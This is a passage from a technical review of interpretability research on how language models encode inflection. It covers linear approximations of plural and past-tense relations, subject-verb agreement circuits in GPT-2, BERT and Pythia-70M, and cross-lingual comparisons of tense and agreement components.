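The words came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has forty relations with fifty word pairs each. The score is the percentage of cases in which the approximation's top token matches GPT-J's.

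| Approximation | Formula | 14 morphological relations | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix and vector | 7Ws + b | 95% | 61% |
| Matrix alone | Ws | 90% | 40% |

Xia and Kalita could not reproduce morphology with addition alone, whether they added b to s or added the average difference between o and s. Both methods did better on relations of meaning and world knowledge. The pattern was similar in Llama-7b, so it does not depend on GPT-J's slightly unusual design, which runs attention and feed-forward layers in parallel.

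The 90 per cent score covers derivations, such as "happy" to "happiness" and "teach" to "teacher", as well as inflections. The best evidence about inflection comes from noun plurals. In a separate count that used the matrix alone, the top prediction was the full plural for all 42 test nouns. The matrix also gave "children" for "child" and "women" for "woman", so it does not simply add "-s". The plurals in the data begin with 47 different tokens, compared with only four for the words formed with "over-", so the matrix could not have scored well by repeating a common answer.

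Matching the top token is a weaker test for some endings. For nouns in "-ness", the matrix predicted the full noun 7 times, only the stem 35 times and something else 6 times. When the tokeniser splits a noun into a stem and "ness", the stem is the correct first token, so a matrix that just copied the adjective would count as a match. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. Their map for finding a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many adjectives and their superlatives begin with the same token.

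Other relations may still be linear despite their low scores. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian a crude approximation. They trained a linear probe to reproduce a model's answers directly and found linear relations that the Jacobian had missed. For the question "What is the tense of the previous sentence?", the probe had to predict the model's answer from the model's state after the sentence alone. The probe's probabilities differed from the model's by 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. Recognising tense is thus close to linear in at least one model, but this test did not cover producing past-tense forms.

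Xia and Kalita also used Llama-7b to test plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. The matrix alone matched the model in 56 per cent of cases, and the matrix and vector together in 68 per cent. For the colours of things, the scores were 19 and 70 per cent, and the vector alone reached 45 per cent. Xia and Kalita conclude that models encode plurals by multiplication regardless of the type of language. The contrast with colours supports some difference between the two relations. But 56 per cent is modest, and only Hungarian, of the four languages, builds words by stringing many endings together. Tokenisation may partly explain the difference from English, since Llama-7b's tokeniser probably splits more words in these languages.

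The evidence has other limits. Xia and Kalita studied only two models, both fairly small, and kept only the cases that each model got right, though these were nearly all of them. They also did not intervene on the models to test whether changing s as the matrix predicts would change the plural the models write. Instead, they cite Hernandez and colleagues, who found that accurate approximations of other relations also tended to predict the effects of interventions.

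### Two verbs worked through

A toy model makes it easier to see what each result implies. Suppose the model represents four words with three numbers each:

walk = (1, 0, 0), go = (0, 1, 0), walked = (1, 0, 1), went = (0, 1, 1)

Suppose three numbers represent each word, with the first two identifying the lemma and the third marking the past tense. Adding (0, 0, 1) then turns "walk" into "walked" and "go" into "went". The same addition works for the irregular "went" because none of the numbers represents spelling.

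Now suppose the model represents the four forms as if they had nothing to do with one another:

walk = (1, 0, 0, 0), go = (0, 1, 0, 0), walked = (0, 0, 1, 0), went = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Suppose "walk", "go", "walked" and "went" each have their own coordinate, in that order. The shift from "walk" to "walked" is (−1, 0, 1, 0), but the shift from "go" to "went" is (0, −1, 0, 1), so adding the same vector to both verbs can't produce both past tenses. The average of the two shifts is (−½, −½, ½, ½). Adding it to "walk" gives (½, −½, ½, ½), where "walk", "walked" and "went" have equal scores.

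A matrix does work if its first column is (0, 0, 1, 0), its second is (0, 0, 0, 1), and the rest is zeros. Multiplying it by "walk" gives the first column, which is "walked", and multiplying it by "go" gives the second, which is "went". This matrix is a single operation for all verbs, but it is a lookup table with one column per verb and contains nothing general about the past tense. A matrix can therefore work even if every form is stored separately.

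A matrix can also imitate addition. Suppose in the first version every verb has an extra number that always equals 1. A matrix can then copy the numbers for the lemma and write the extra 1 into the position for the past tense. Real nouns and verbs may well share such a component, which would explain why Xia and Kalita's matrix did almost as well without b. Their view that models encode morphology by multiplication rather than addition therefore rests mainly on the finding that addition by itself failed.

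### Why addition can work in one experiment and fail in another

The two papers measured different parts of the computation, which may be why they seem to disagree about addition. Merullo and colleagues added their vector at the last position in the final six layers, when the model was already about to write the present-tense verb. Their starting and target states were both in the form that the final scoring step uses. Xia and Kalita started from the state at the subject word in layers 3–9 of GPT-J and tried to predict the last-layer state from which the model writes the answer. Between those two points, the model may also change how it represents the word, and adding a single vector cannot do this for all words.

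Suppose the toy model's middle layers swap the first two numbers, so that "walk" is (0, 1, 0) there and "go" is (1, 0, 0). Adding (0, 0, 1) to the middle-layer state for "walk" gives (0, 1, 1), which the final scoring step treats as "went". If a matrix first swaps the numbers back, the same addition gives "walked". Adding a vector at Xia and Kalita's starting point would then fail even if the model later formed the past tense by addition.

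The two sets of results would be reconciled if the model first changes the format of the word's representation and then adds a fixed vector, but the experiments overlap too little to confirm this. Merullo and colleagues' past-tense vector had only weak effects in GPT-J, where Xia and Kalita did most of their work. Xia and Kalita's clearest result is for noun plurals, where Merullo and colleagues found little sign of their mechanism. A direct test would compare adding a fixed vector with applying a matrix, using the same words in the same model, once from the subject word in a middle layer and once from the last position in a late layer. If the hypothesis is right, the fixed vector should do much better from the later starting point.

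The scores of 7.8 and 90 per cent are not comparable. Merullo and colleagues tried to make the model write a past tense in a context that strongly favoured the present-tense verb. Xia and Kalita tried to predict what the model would write anyway, in prompts that already showed which form to produce.

### What success on new words shows

Xia and Kalita tested their matrices on words outside the eight examples, but this does not rule out a lookup table because they did not fit the matrices to the example pairs. The test would have ruled one out if they had. In the second toy model, for example, a matrix fitted only to "walk" and "walked" has an empty second column and produces nothing for "go".

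The matrix is a Jacobian, calculated from the model's own response to small changes in its input. If the model's layers work like a full lookup table, moving the representation of "walk" slightly towards "go" moves the output slightly towards "went", so the Jacobian at "walk" already contains the entry for "go". The matrix would then succeed on "go" because the model has stored "went", and success on a word outside the examples wouldn't show whether the model has a general operation.

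The test does count against another kind of lookup, in which a feed-forward unit is active only for one noun, such as "child", and promotes its plural, "children". When the word is "society", the "child" unit is inactive and small changes to the state do not activate it, so a Jacobian calculated there would miss its contribution. If the model relied on a separate unit for each noun, the matrix should have failed on most of the 42 test nouns. Such units could still operate in the first few layers, before the starting point of the measurement, and add information about "children" to the state for "child".

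A matrix used as a lookup table can store as many unrelated input-output pairs as its input has dimensions. For GPT-J this is 4,096, slightly more than the 4,039 verbs on Kirov and Cotterell's list. The practical limit must be lower, because the hidden states also carry other information.

Maps fitted to word pairs are a fairer test of generalisation, because they can't contain entries for words left out of the fitting. Christ and colleagues trained compact maps of this kind for 79 relations. On new words, the maps were right 42 per cent of the time on average, while always guessing the most common answer was right 30 per cent of the time. This average covers many kinds of relation, so the figure for inflection could be much higher or lower.

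Christ and colleagues also applied each map to words from other relations and found that the maps often extract a broad property. For example, the map for the country of a capital city has much in common with the map for the country of a dish. The same check would be useful for inflection. If a map made for plurals turned the verb "walk" into "walks", it would probably represent the ending "-s" rather than plural number.

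Invented words would also make a good test, as long as the experimenter looks at the errors. A lookup matrix has no column for "wug", but the state for "wug" may resemble the state for "bug". If the state for "wug" is 0.8 times the vector for "bug" plus 0.6 times something new, the lookup matrix turns it into 0.8 times the vector for "bugs", and the model writes "bugs". A matrix that adds a plural feature and keeps the rest of the state would give "wugs". Rumelhart and McClelland's network, also a single matrix of weights, behaved like the lookup matrix when it gave "slept" as the past tense of "slip".

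## How the subject's number reaches the verb in English

After "The key to the cabinets", a language model should write "is". A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would write "are", so a correct answer rules out that strategy. But the model could still be copying the number of the first noun, "key". That strategy fails after "The friend that the lawyers", where the next verb belongs to "lawyers" and should be "like". Neither strategy gives the right verb in both cases.

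Agreement mainly tests feature assignment, so the experiments below can show whether models have a general way of carrying number from a noun to a verb, but they provide little evidence about how models build forms such as "walked".

### Two patterns of neuron effects

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first large studies of agreement in transformers to change activations instead of only reading them. The researchers tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet. They generated the sentences from templates so that the models could not rely on word combinations from their training text. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

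| Structure | Prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete | confuses |
| One adverb | The kids gently | admire |
| Two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately | avoids |
| Prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars | approves |
| After a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love | confuses |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers | like |

They measured a model's preference as the odds of the correct verb form against the incorrect one. The total effect of swapping the subject's number is then

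total effect = (odds after the singular subject × odds after the plural subject) − 1

A total effect of 1,000 corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct form after both subjects. When the subject stood directly before the verb, the average effect ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 across models and did not consistently increase with model size. The type of words between subject and verb mattered more than the distance. Adverbs raised the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while prepositional phrases and relative clauses lowered it.

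To find where the models process number, Finlayson and colleagues replaced each neuron's value, one neuron at a time, with its value when the subject had the other number. They averaged the effects of the top 5 per cent of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, these effects kept rising towards the last layers when the subject was next to the verb. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these models have two mechanisms for agreement. XLNet showed only the second pattern, in every structure. They suggested that it had developed a single mechanism because it processes words in many different orders during training.

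The two patterns may have a simpler cause, since one procedure could produce both. The last layer feeds the prediction directly, so changing number neurons there at the final token should have had some effect. The fall to zero suggests that the experiment changed neurons at the subject's position instead. If the subject is the final token, a late change can still affect the verb. If other words follow, an attention head has to carry the number forward, and a change in the last layer comes too late. XLNet predicts each word from a separate position that does not yet contain a word, so an attention head has to carry the number even from an adjacent subject. That would explain why XLNet has only one curve.

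Finlayson and colleagues also compared which neurons had the largest effects in different structures. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, similar structures shared more of these neurons, and the overlap resembled a scale of syntactic similarity that the researchers had drawn up. The match is suggestive, but they chose the layer where it was closest and had adjusted the scale to better fit human intuitions. Attention heads gave no consistent results, even though only attention can move information about number from one word to another. The positive and negative effects of individual heads nearly cancelled out, as they might if many heads each contribute a little or if some compensate for others.

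### A number subspace in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, changed number as a whole instead of neuron by neuron. They used BERT, which reads the entire sentence and fills in a missing word, and gave it sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [blank] happy". They trained a linear probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, removed the direction it had found, and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave up to eight directions b₁ to b₈, which together form a number subspace. They then changed a hidden state h to

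h′ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ

where λⱼ is the state's coordinate along direction bⱼ. Setting α to 1 erases the number coordinates, and setting it to 2 reverses their signs. The main results used α = 5, which turns a coordinate of 3 into −12, so the changed states may lie far outside BERT's normal range. Smaller values gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

When Hao and Linzen changed every position in layer 8 of BERT, its accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" fell from 91.7 to 15.4 per cent. If half the test sentences had singular subjects, BERT must have chosen the wrong verb in at least 69 per cent of the sentences of each number, so the change worked for both singular and plural subjects. This result shows that the directions they used can control the verb, which a successful probe does not show. In earlier work on the same sentences, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues had lowered accuracy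 by at most 35 percentage points.

Changing layer 8 only at the subject's position reduced accuracy to 57.5 per cent. Hao and Linzen traced this weaker effect to sentences with a second cue to number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Changes at the subject's position had no effect in such sentences, even when combined with changes at "admires", so other positions must also have held the information. When the subject was the only cue, a change at its position anywhere from the start of the model to layer 6 brought accuracy close to zero.

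In layers 10–12, the directions found at the subject no longer affected the verb, but those found at the position of the missing verb did, reducing accuracy to 7.6 per cent in layer 12. BERT therefore seems to move number from the subject to the verb and to encode it differently there. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding of separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. Twenty-five other versions of BERT, trained from different random starting points, gave similar results.

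If the model represents number separately from a noun's meaning, changing the number should leave the meaning intact. Hao and Linzen came close to testing this when they applied the change to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas changing eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53 times higher. But these words may have very small coordinates in the number subspace. To show that the subspace contains only number, an experimenter would have to change the number of "author" and check that BERT then treats it as "authors" and not as some other plural noun.

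### Sparse features for agreement

A subspace shows that number is present but not which parts of the model pass it on. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for those parts in Pythia-70M, a model with only six layers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they first trained sparse autoencoders. These are secondary networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large stock:

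x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not capture. Most strengths are zero for any given activation. The autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers.

Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect, because patching every feature separately would take too many runs. They multiplied the change in the feature by the rate at which the model's preference responds to it, averaged over ten intermediate values. They did this for four of the structures in the table above, leaving out the two with adverbs. Fewer than 100 features and error terms reproduced most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because one error term is a whole vector and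 can carry far more information than one neuron. The model also performed much worse when they removed the error terms from the residual stream.

The circuit for agreement after a relative clause has 86 parts, few enough to label by hand. Some parts recognise a singular or plural subject and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help move the subject's number to the end of it. The circuit overlapped heavily with the one for prepositional phrases, but less with those for subjects next to their verbs. This is good evidence that the model treats "to the cabinets" and "that the cabinets hide" alike. However, the labelled circuit reproduced only 21 per cent of the model's performance, so most of the computation lies outside it.

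Marks and colleagues measured performance only from layer 2 onwards, because components in earlier layers tend to deal with specific words and may not work for nouns outside the sample. The early steps of the process may therefore depend on the individual noun, even if the later ones do not.

### From plural noun to plural verb in Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced number through the same model in more detail. They trained autoencoders on the output of every attention and feed-forward layer and on the vectors that represent the model's vocabulary at input and output. They used three of Marks and colleagues' sentence sets and added 200 pairs with long relative clauses, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for".

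Their measure of the model's preference covers 367 pairs of verb forms. If they had used only "is" and "are", they might have found features for "is walking" rather than for number. The measure gives likely verbs more weight because the model is unreliable on unlikely ones. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005.

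To find candidate features, Solinsky and Pakhomov compared each feature's values in singular and plural sentences using Cliff's delta. This statistic is 1 if every plural value is higher than every singular one, −1 if the reverse is true, and near 0 if the two sets overlap heavily. They kept features with scores above 0.7 or below −0.7, then patched each one with its value from the matching sentence of the opposite grammatical number. They measured how strongly each feature was linked to a later feature, or to the choice of verb, on the same scale as recovery in activation patching.

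One feature marks plural nouns after the first feed-forward layer, and another promotes plural verbs at the final token. Setting the noun feature to its singular value moved the verb feature 75 per cent of the way to its own singular value. Solinsky and Pakhomov kept features and links with a strength above 0.2.

They had learned not to rely on adding features alone. Adding one fifth-layer feature to sentences with a relative clause strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal use, however, the feature followed the noun inside the clause and not the main subject, so the model could not have been using it to make the main verb agree. An intervention can work through something the model does not use for the task, as with Makelov and colleagues' idle pathways.

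The vector for a plural subject noun already contains plural features, and the first feed-forward layer, which has access only to that word, produces more from it. Attention heads then carry this information to the final token, where it mainly suppresses a feature that raises the scores of singular verbs such as "is", "has", "says" and "contains". The study could not identify why this feature is active by default. Another feature promotes plural verbs such as "are", "have" and "contain", but suppressing the singular feature had more influence on the choice of verb.

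The middle of the path depends on the structure:

- In "The friend that the lawyers", the subject is the final token, so no attention head has to move its number.
- When other words follow the subject, one route goes directly from the subject to the final token.
- A second route for separated subjects goes through the word after the subject, such as "that". There a singular feature and a plural feature compete to control a plural-verb feature further on. The singular feature normally holds the plural-verb feature back, and a plural subject removes that restraint.

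The circuit for long relative clauses was too complex to draw, but all its important features were on the subject, on "that" or on the final token, so lengthening the clause did not add more intermediate positions. The circuit was also the only one in Pythia where features for singular nouns appeared.

The route through "that" also explains some of the model's mistakes. After a plural subject, the model copies the plural-verb feature onto every word of the relative clause, even where the next verb should be singular. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb belongs to "mother", but the plural signal from "boys" remains. Removing the feature from the final token strengthened the preference for a singular verb. Finlayson and colleagues had seen the same kind of error in GPT-2. A plural noun before the clause greatly weakened agreement with a singular subject inside it, while a singular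 noun there weakened agreement only slightly.

Solinsky and Pakhomov had less success in explaining how attention finds the subject. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. In the head that carries much of the plural signal, removing one of the autoencoder's query features weakened the link by more than half in 11.0 per cent of cases, compared with 11.6 per cent when random directions were removed. The features they found therefore do not explain at all how the head attends to "key" rather than "cabinets", which is the difficult part of the task.

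### Whether singular is the default

Almost all the noun features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M were stronger for plurals. They conclude that the model marks plural nouns and treats anything unmarked as singular, and that Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b do much the same. As further evidence, they report that removing a plural feature from a plural noun usually had more effect than adding it to a singular one.

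The table gives the strength of the most influential feature in each model. The features come from the models' input embeddings. A strength of 1 means the swap moved the preference for singular or plural verbs all the way to its value in the other sentence.

| Model and structure | Removing the plural feature | Adding the plural feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, after a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
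| Pythia-70M, prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M, inside a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b, after a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b, prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b, inside a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, after a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, inside a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

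In Llama, adding the feature worked better than removing it, so only the scarcity of singular features supports the default there. They found one singular feature in Llama and none in Gemma. The check on the larger models also covers only the noun, so it shows that number begins in a similar way in all three models, but not that Gemma and Llama pass it to the verb by the same routes.

In Pythia, the difference between adding and removing could have another cause. For agreement after a relative clause, the strengths from removing each of eight plural features separately add up to 3.6, while those from adding each one add up to 0.79. If the features contributed independently, removing them could not account for more than three times the whole difference between singular and plural. A later layer might instead treat a noun as plural only when all eight features are present. Removing any one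 would then make the noun singular, while adding one to a singular noun would do nothing. A model that represented singular and plural on equal terms could behave this way if it combined several signs of plurality. Adding all eight features together would test this explanation, because a singular noun should then become fully plural.

Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 always agreed more confidently with plural subjects, and suggested that plural verbs might be its default. Their finding can be consistent with a singular default, because they measured something different from Solinsky and Pakhomov. Suppose the subject's number adds 2 to the log odds of the correct verb, and a form without "-s", such as "walk", gets an extra 1 after any subject. The log odds of the correct form are then 3 after a plural subject and 1 after a singular one. GPT-2 would agree more confidently with plural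 subjects even if it represented the two numbers equally well. The extra 1 cancels out of Solinsky and Pakhomov's measure of strength, which compares differences between sentences. A model could therefore generally prefer "walk" to "walks" and still treat unmarked nouns as singular.

BERT fits the default less well, since reversing the number coordinates seems to have worked in both directions. Unlike the other models, it processes the whole sentence, and the large value of α may have forced a plural reading that a normal change would not.

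### Whether the noun's meaning matters

Pythia's plural features respond to different kinds of noun. One is strongest for people and organisations ("women", "teachers", "companies"), another mostly for objects ("lamps", "trucks", "cameras"), and a third for art, learning and religion ("songs", "poets", "churches"). The model therefore doesn't begin with a single plural marker that is independent of meaning. The feature for people also responds to "men" and "children", so it can't simply be detecting a final "-s".

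Several of these features affect the verb in all the sentence sets, and they feed into the same features that choose it. The model may recognise plurals by their meaning and then discard that meaning before choosing the verb. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have split one plural feature into several, as Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect it did elsewhere in the model. Gemma and Llama each had one dominant plural feature, even though their autoencoders had more features available, so dividing plurals by meaning seems less likely to be necessary for agreement.

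The same singular-verb feature promotes "says" and "contains", which have little meaning in common. This is some evidence against semantic composition, in the sense of combining the verb's meaning with number. The feature also promotes both irregular forms such as "is" and "has" and regular ones such as "thinks", so choosing between singular and plural doesn't seem to need a separate route for irregular verbs.

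### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) reached a different conclusion about irregular verbs. Africa searched for a circuit among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. In the base case, the model reads a singular name such as "Alice" and should prefer "walks" to "walk". He ranked the heads by the effect of patching them. He then went through them one at a time and added those that improved accuracy, while replacing the outputs of all the other heads with activations from random prompts. Finally, he expanded the circuit for harder cases.

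| Setting | Heads | Circuit accuracy | Full model, same comparison | Full model, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Plural subject | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Past tense | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Africa suggests that irregular verbs need so many heads because the model has to memorise their forms. His example, "eat", does not support this. Its past tense, "ate", is irregular, but the pair he gives, "eats" and "eat", is as regular as "walks" and "walk". To test irregular agreement, he would have needed "is", "has", "does" or "says". His data also include past-tense prompts, where "ate" would test memory, but mixing the tenses would not show which one required the extra heads.

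The full model's results make the explanation even less likely. After a singular pronoun such as "She", with no introductory phrase, GPT-2 chose the correct present-tense form for 62 per cent of the regular prompts and all of the irregular ones. The irregular verbs in the experiment may have been easier, perhaps because they were more common.

Random choice would give an accuracy of 0.5. In the base case, the full model scores 0.20 above this and the circuit 0.15, so the circuit keeps 75 per cent of the model's advantage over chance. For irregular verbs it keeps 74 per cent (0.32 out of 0.43). The larger circuit may therefore have needed more heads because the full model performed better, not because the verbs were irregular. The baselines are also uncertain, since the two sets of results for the full model differ by 0.31 for irregular verbs, far more than the gap between circuit and model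 that the search was meant to close.

For plural subjects the circuit keeps only 8 per cent of the advantage, so Africa had not found a circuit for agreement in general. This also casts doubt on whether the 12 heads for the base case track number. Every base prompt has a singular subject, so heads that favoured "walks" after any subject would score perfectly. A better test would require the same heads to choose "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after a plural subject.

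Africa warns against drawing conclusions from the poor circuits, since adding heads one at a time can miss heads that work only in combination. He also searched only among attention heads and left the feed-forward layers intact. In Pythia-70M, feed-forward layers help to recognise the plural noun. His plural prompts further weaken the comparison, because subjects like "Alice and Bob" are plural without containing a plural noun.

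Some of Africa's other settings do not test agreement. The verb is "walk" after both "Alice does not" and "Alice and Bob do not". His most complex setting combined negation with a plural pronoun, the past tense and an irregular verb. GPT-2 scored 1.00 there, but it only had to choose the base form after "did not", which is correct for any subject. The perfect score therefore does not show that the model handles agreement better in complex sentences, although Africa assumes this in his discussion of redundant mechanisms.

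### One rule or several procedures

Pythia-70M connects many different nouns with the same small group of verb features, which cover both regular and irregular verbs. In BERT, changing one small subspace switches the verb between singular and plural in most sentences. Both results favour a rule, because they would be unlikely if the models had memorised which verb form follows each noun.

The different routes are weaker evidence against a rule than they seem, because even a model that applied a rule perfectly would use different components when the subject is the last word than when other words follow it. Bayat Makou and colleagues' smaller study of agreement also suggests that circuits with different connections can perform the same function.

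The interference between routes is harder to reconcile with a single rule. A rule that makes each verb agree with its own subject would not send the number of "boys" to the verb whose subject is "mother". Pythia-70M seems to spread the plural signal widely and rely on other signals to override it where it does not belong. BERT also uses any available cue to number, including another verb. The behavior of both models looks more like several partial procedures that usually agree than like one rule, although a larger model might separate these procedures better.

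The model could also rely on storage for the first step, recognising the noun's number. "Keys" is usually a single token, so the model has to learn that it is plural, much as it does with "children". A general procedure could then carry the stored number to the verb. None of these experiments separates recognising the number from carrying it to the verb, because none used invented nouns. After "The wug near the cars" and "The wugs near the car", a model with a general procedure should choose the right verb whenever it has recognised the noun's number. If it fails on "wugs", the experimenter could copy the plural feature from "keys" onto the invented noun. A switch to "are" would then show that the model had failed to recognise the plural but could still pass it on to the verb.

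## Comparing languages that mark inflection with languages that do not

English marks past time on the verb, as in "yesterday I walked". Chinese leaves the verb unchanged and indicates the time with a word such as "yesterday". A model that handles both languages must process the same meaning in each, but it has to change the verb only in English. Components that the model uses in English but not in Chinese are therefore candidates for realisation, the step that produces "walked" from "walk" plus past. Components that it uses in both are more likely to handle the verb's identity or the meaning of the sentence.

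The comparison only partly isolates realisation. In English, the model must also select the past tense, which Chinese grammar does not require. A component used only for English could therefore be involved in either selecting the tense or producing the inflected form.

### Past tense in English and Chinese

*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared English and Chinese in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, a small model with a strong focus on both languages. The main English prompt had the form "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", and the Chinese prompt was an exact translation. English requires "visited", while Chinese repeats the verb unchanged. The study used 62 verbs, all regular in English and single tokens in both languages.

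The model preferred the past form to the present form for 60 of the English verbs, and the past form was its top prediction for 36. In Chinese, the expected verb was the top prediction for only 16 of the 62 (25.81 per cent). The Chinese results therefore come from a task that the model usually did not complete as expected.

Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find which attention heads affect the choice between past and present in English. They could not use it in Chinese, which has no pair of forms to patch between, so they also measured how much each head added to the residual stream and counted how often its contribution passed a threshold. This second method shows only which heads are active in each language.

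Path patching identified two heads in layer 19 whose outputs raise the scores of "was", "were" and many unrelated past-tense verbs, as well as Chinese verbs followed by "了", a particle that often marks an action as completed. At least one of the two is often active in English but rarely in Chinese. Three heads in layer 21, which the researchers call copy heads, matter in both languages. They promote all forms of the verb in the prompt, along with its synonyms, antonyms and words with similar spelling. The researchers then removed each group by setting its output to zero.

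| Removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads (layer 19) | Correct past form keeps roughly the same rank; present forms rise 83 places on average | Correct verb rises 5 places |
| Copy heads (layer 21) | Past forms fall 142 places, present forms 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Feed-forward layers 20–23 | Correct form is the top prediction for 11 verbs instead of 36 | Correct verb is the top prediction for 15 verbs instead of 16 |

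The copy heads supply the verb in both languages, but the late feed-forward layers seem to matter only in English. Without those layers, the model ranked the past form above the present in 47 per cent of cases, about chance, down from 97 per cent. In one example "visited" fell one place in the ranking, while "visit", "visits" and two Chinese verbs meaning "visit" moved to the top. The model could still select the right verb but not the right form. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward layers turn a present-tense verb into its past tense.

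Zhang and colleagues also call the past-tense heads crucial for English, which is harder to reconcile with their results. Removing these heads hardly affected the correct verb and mainly favored the competing present-tense form. The heads seem to suppress the present tense more than they produce the past, much as a plural subject in Pythia-70M mainly suppresses singular verb forms.

The copy heads promote Chinese words for "visit", which suggests that they carry something closer to the verb's meaning than to its English spelling. Semantic composition needs such a representation, to which the model could add past tense. But the same heads also promote words that only look similar, and a rule could equally take its stem from these heads. The experiment used only regular verbs, so it can't show whether "went" depends on the same feed-forward layers. Every past form was also a single token, so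 the model never had to attach "-ed" to a stem.

The Chinese task also differs from the English one in that its answer is a word the model has just read. The feed-forward layers might be needed whenever the answer is not an exact copy, whether or not tense is involved. An English prompt that requires a copy, such as "Now I visit. Tomorrow I will also", could serve as a control. If the model still produced "visit" with the layers removed, they would be needed for changing a word's form and not for English in general. A task such as giving a word's opposite would show whether they are also needed for other changes.

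### Person and number in 29 languages

Two languages can differ in many ways besides tense, so a larger sample makes it easier to see whether inflection is responsible. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied present-tense agreement in 29 languages, using six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the person or number of its subject. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it does not. Swedish, for example, uses "talar" in both "I speak" and "they speak". English is in between, changing the verb only in the third person singular.

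The prompts followed the pattern "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. The researchers patched one attention head at a time between prompts that differed only in the pronoun, for example from "he" to "I". They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token. Spanish "meto" ("I put") and "metes" ("you put") qualify when the tokeniser splits them into "met" plus "o" or "es". "Conozco" and "conoces" ("know") do not, because their stems split differently. With "met" already in place, the model only has to predict the ending, which is much closer to adding a suffix than choosing between "is" and "are". However, the filter probably also removes many verbs with irregular stems.

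Gidi and colleagues measured each head's effect in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the score of the correct form:

T = (1/n) Σᵢ [Lᵢ,patched(correct) − Lᵢ,corrupted(correct)]

Here Lᵢ is the logit for prompt i, and n is the number of prompts. Minimal-pair recovery, P, is the usual recovery measure, based on the logit difference between the correct form and the competing form. If a head raises the logits of "o" and "es" by 1 each, T is 1 but P is 0, because the difference between them has not changed. Only P isolates inflection, but it requires two different forms. T also works for Swedish, where changing the pronoun can alter the logit of "talar" even though the correct form stays the same.

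The researchers compared each pair of languages by correlating the absolute effects of every head in one language with those in the other, within the same model and for the same change of pronoun. Across the conjugating languages, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59.

| Pronouns compared | Average correlation, patching from first to second | Average correlation, reverse direction |
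|---|---|---|
| "I" and "you" (singular) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "I" and "he" | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| "We" and "they" | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| "He" and "they" | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The correlations are positive throughout, but they vary widely between pairs of languages, with a standard deviation of 0.32. They also lack a baseline from an unrelated task. Zhang and colleagues had such a baseline for a different task, in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. In BLOOM-560M, head activity on that task correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, but head activity on the English name task and the English past-tense task also correlated at 0.48. Those figures measure activity, not causal effect, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.59. They show, however, that two tasks with little in common can correlate substantially, probably because some heads are useful for almost everything. Also, because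 the correlations use absolute values, a head counts as shared even if it helps the correct form in one language and hurts it in another.

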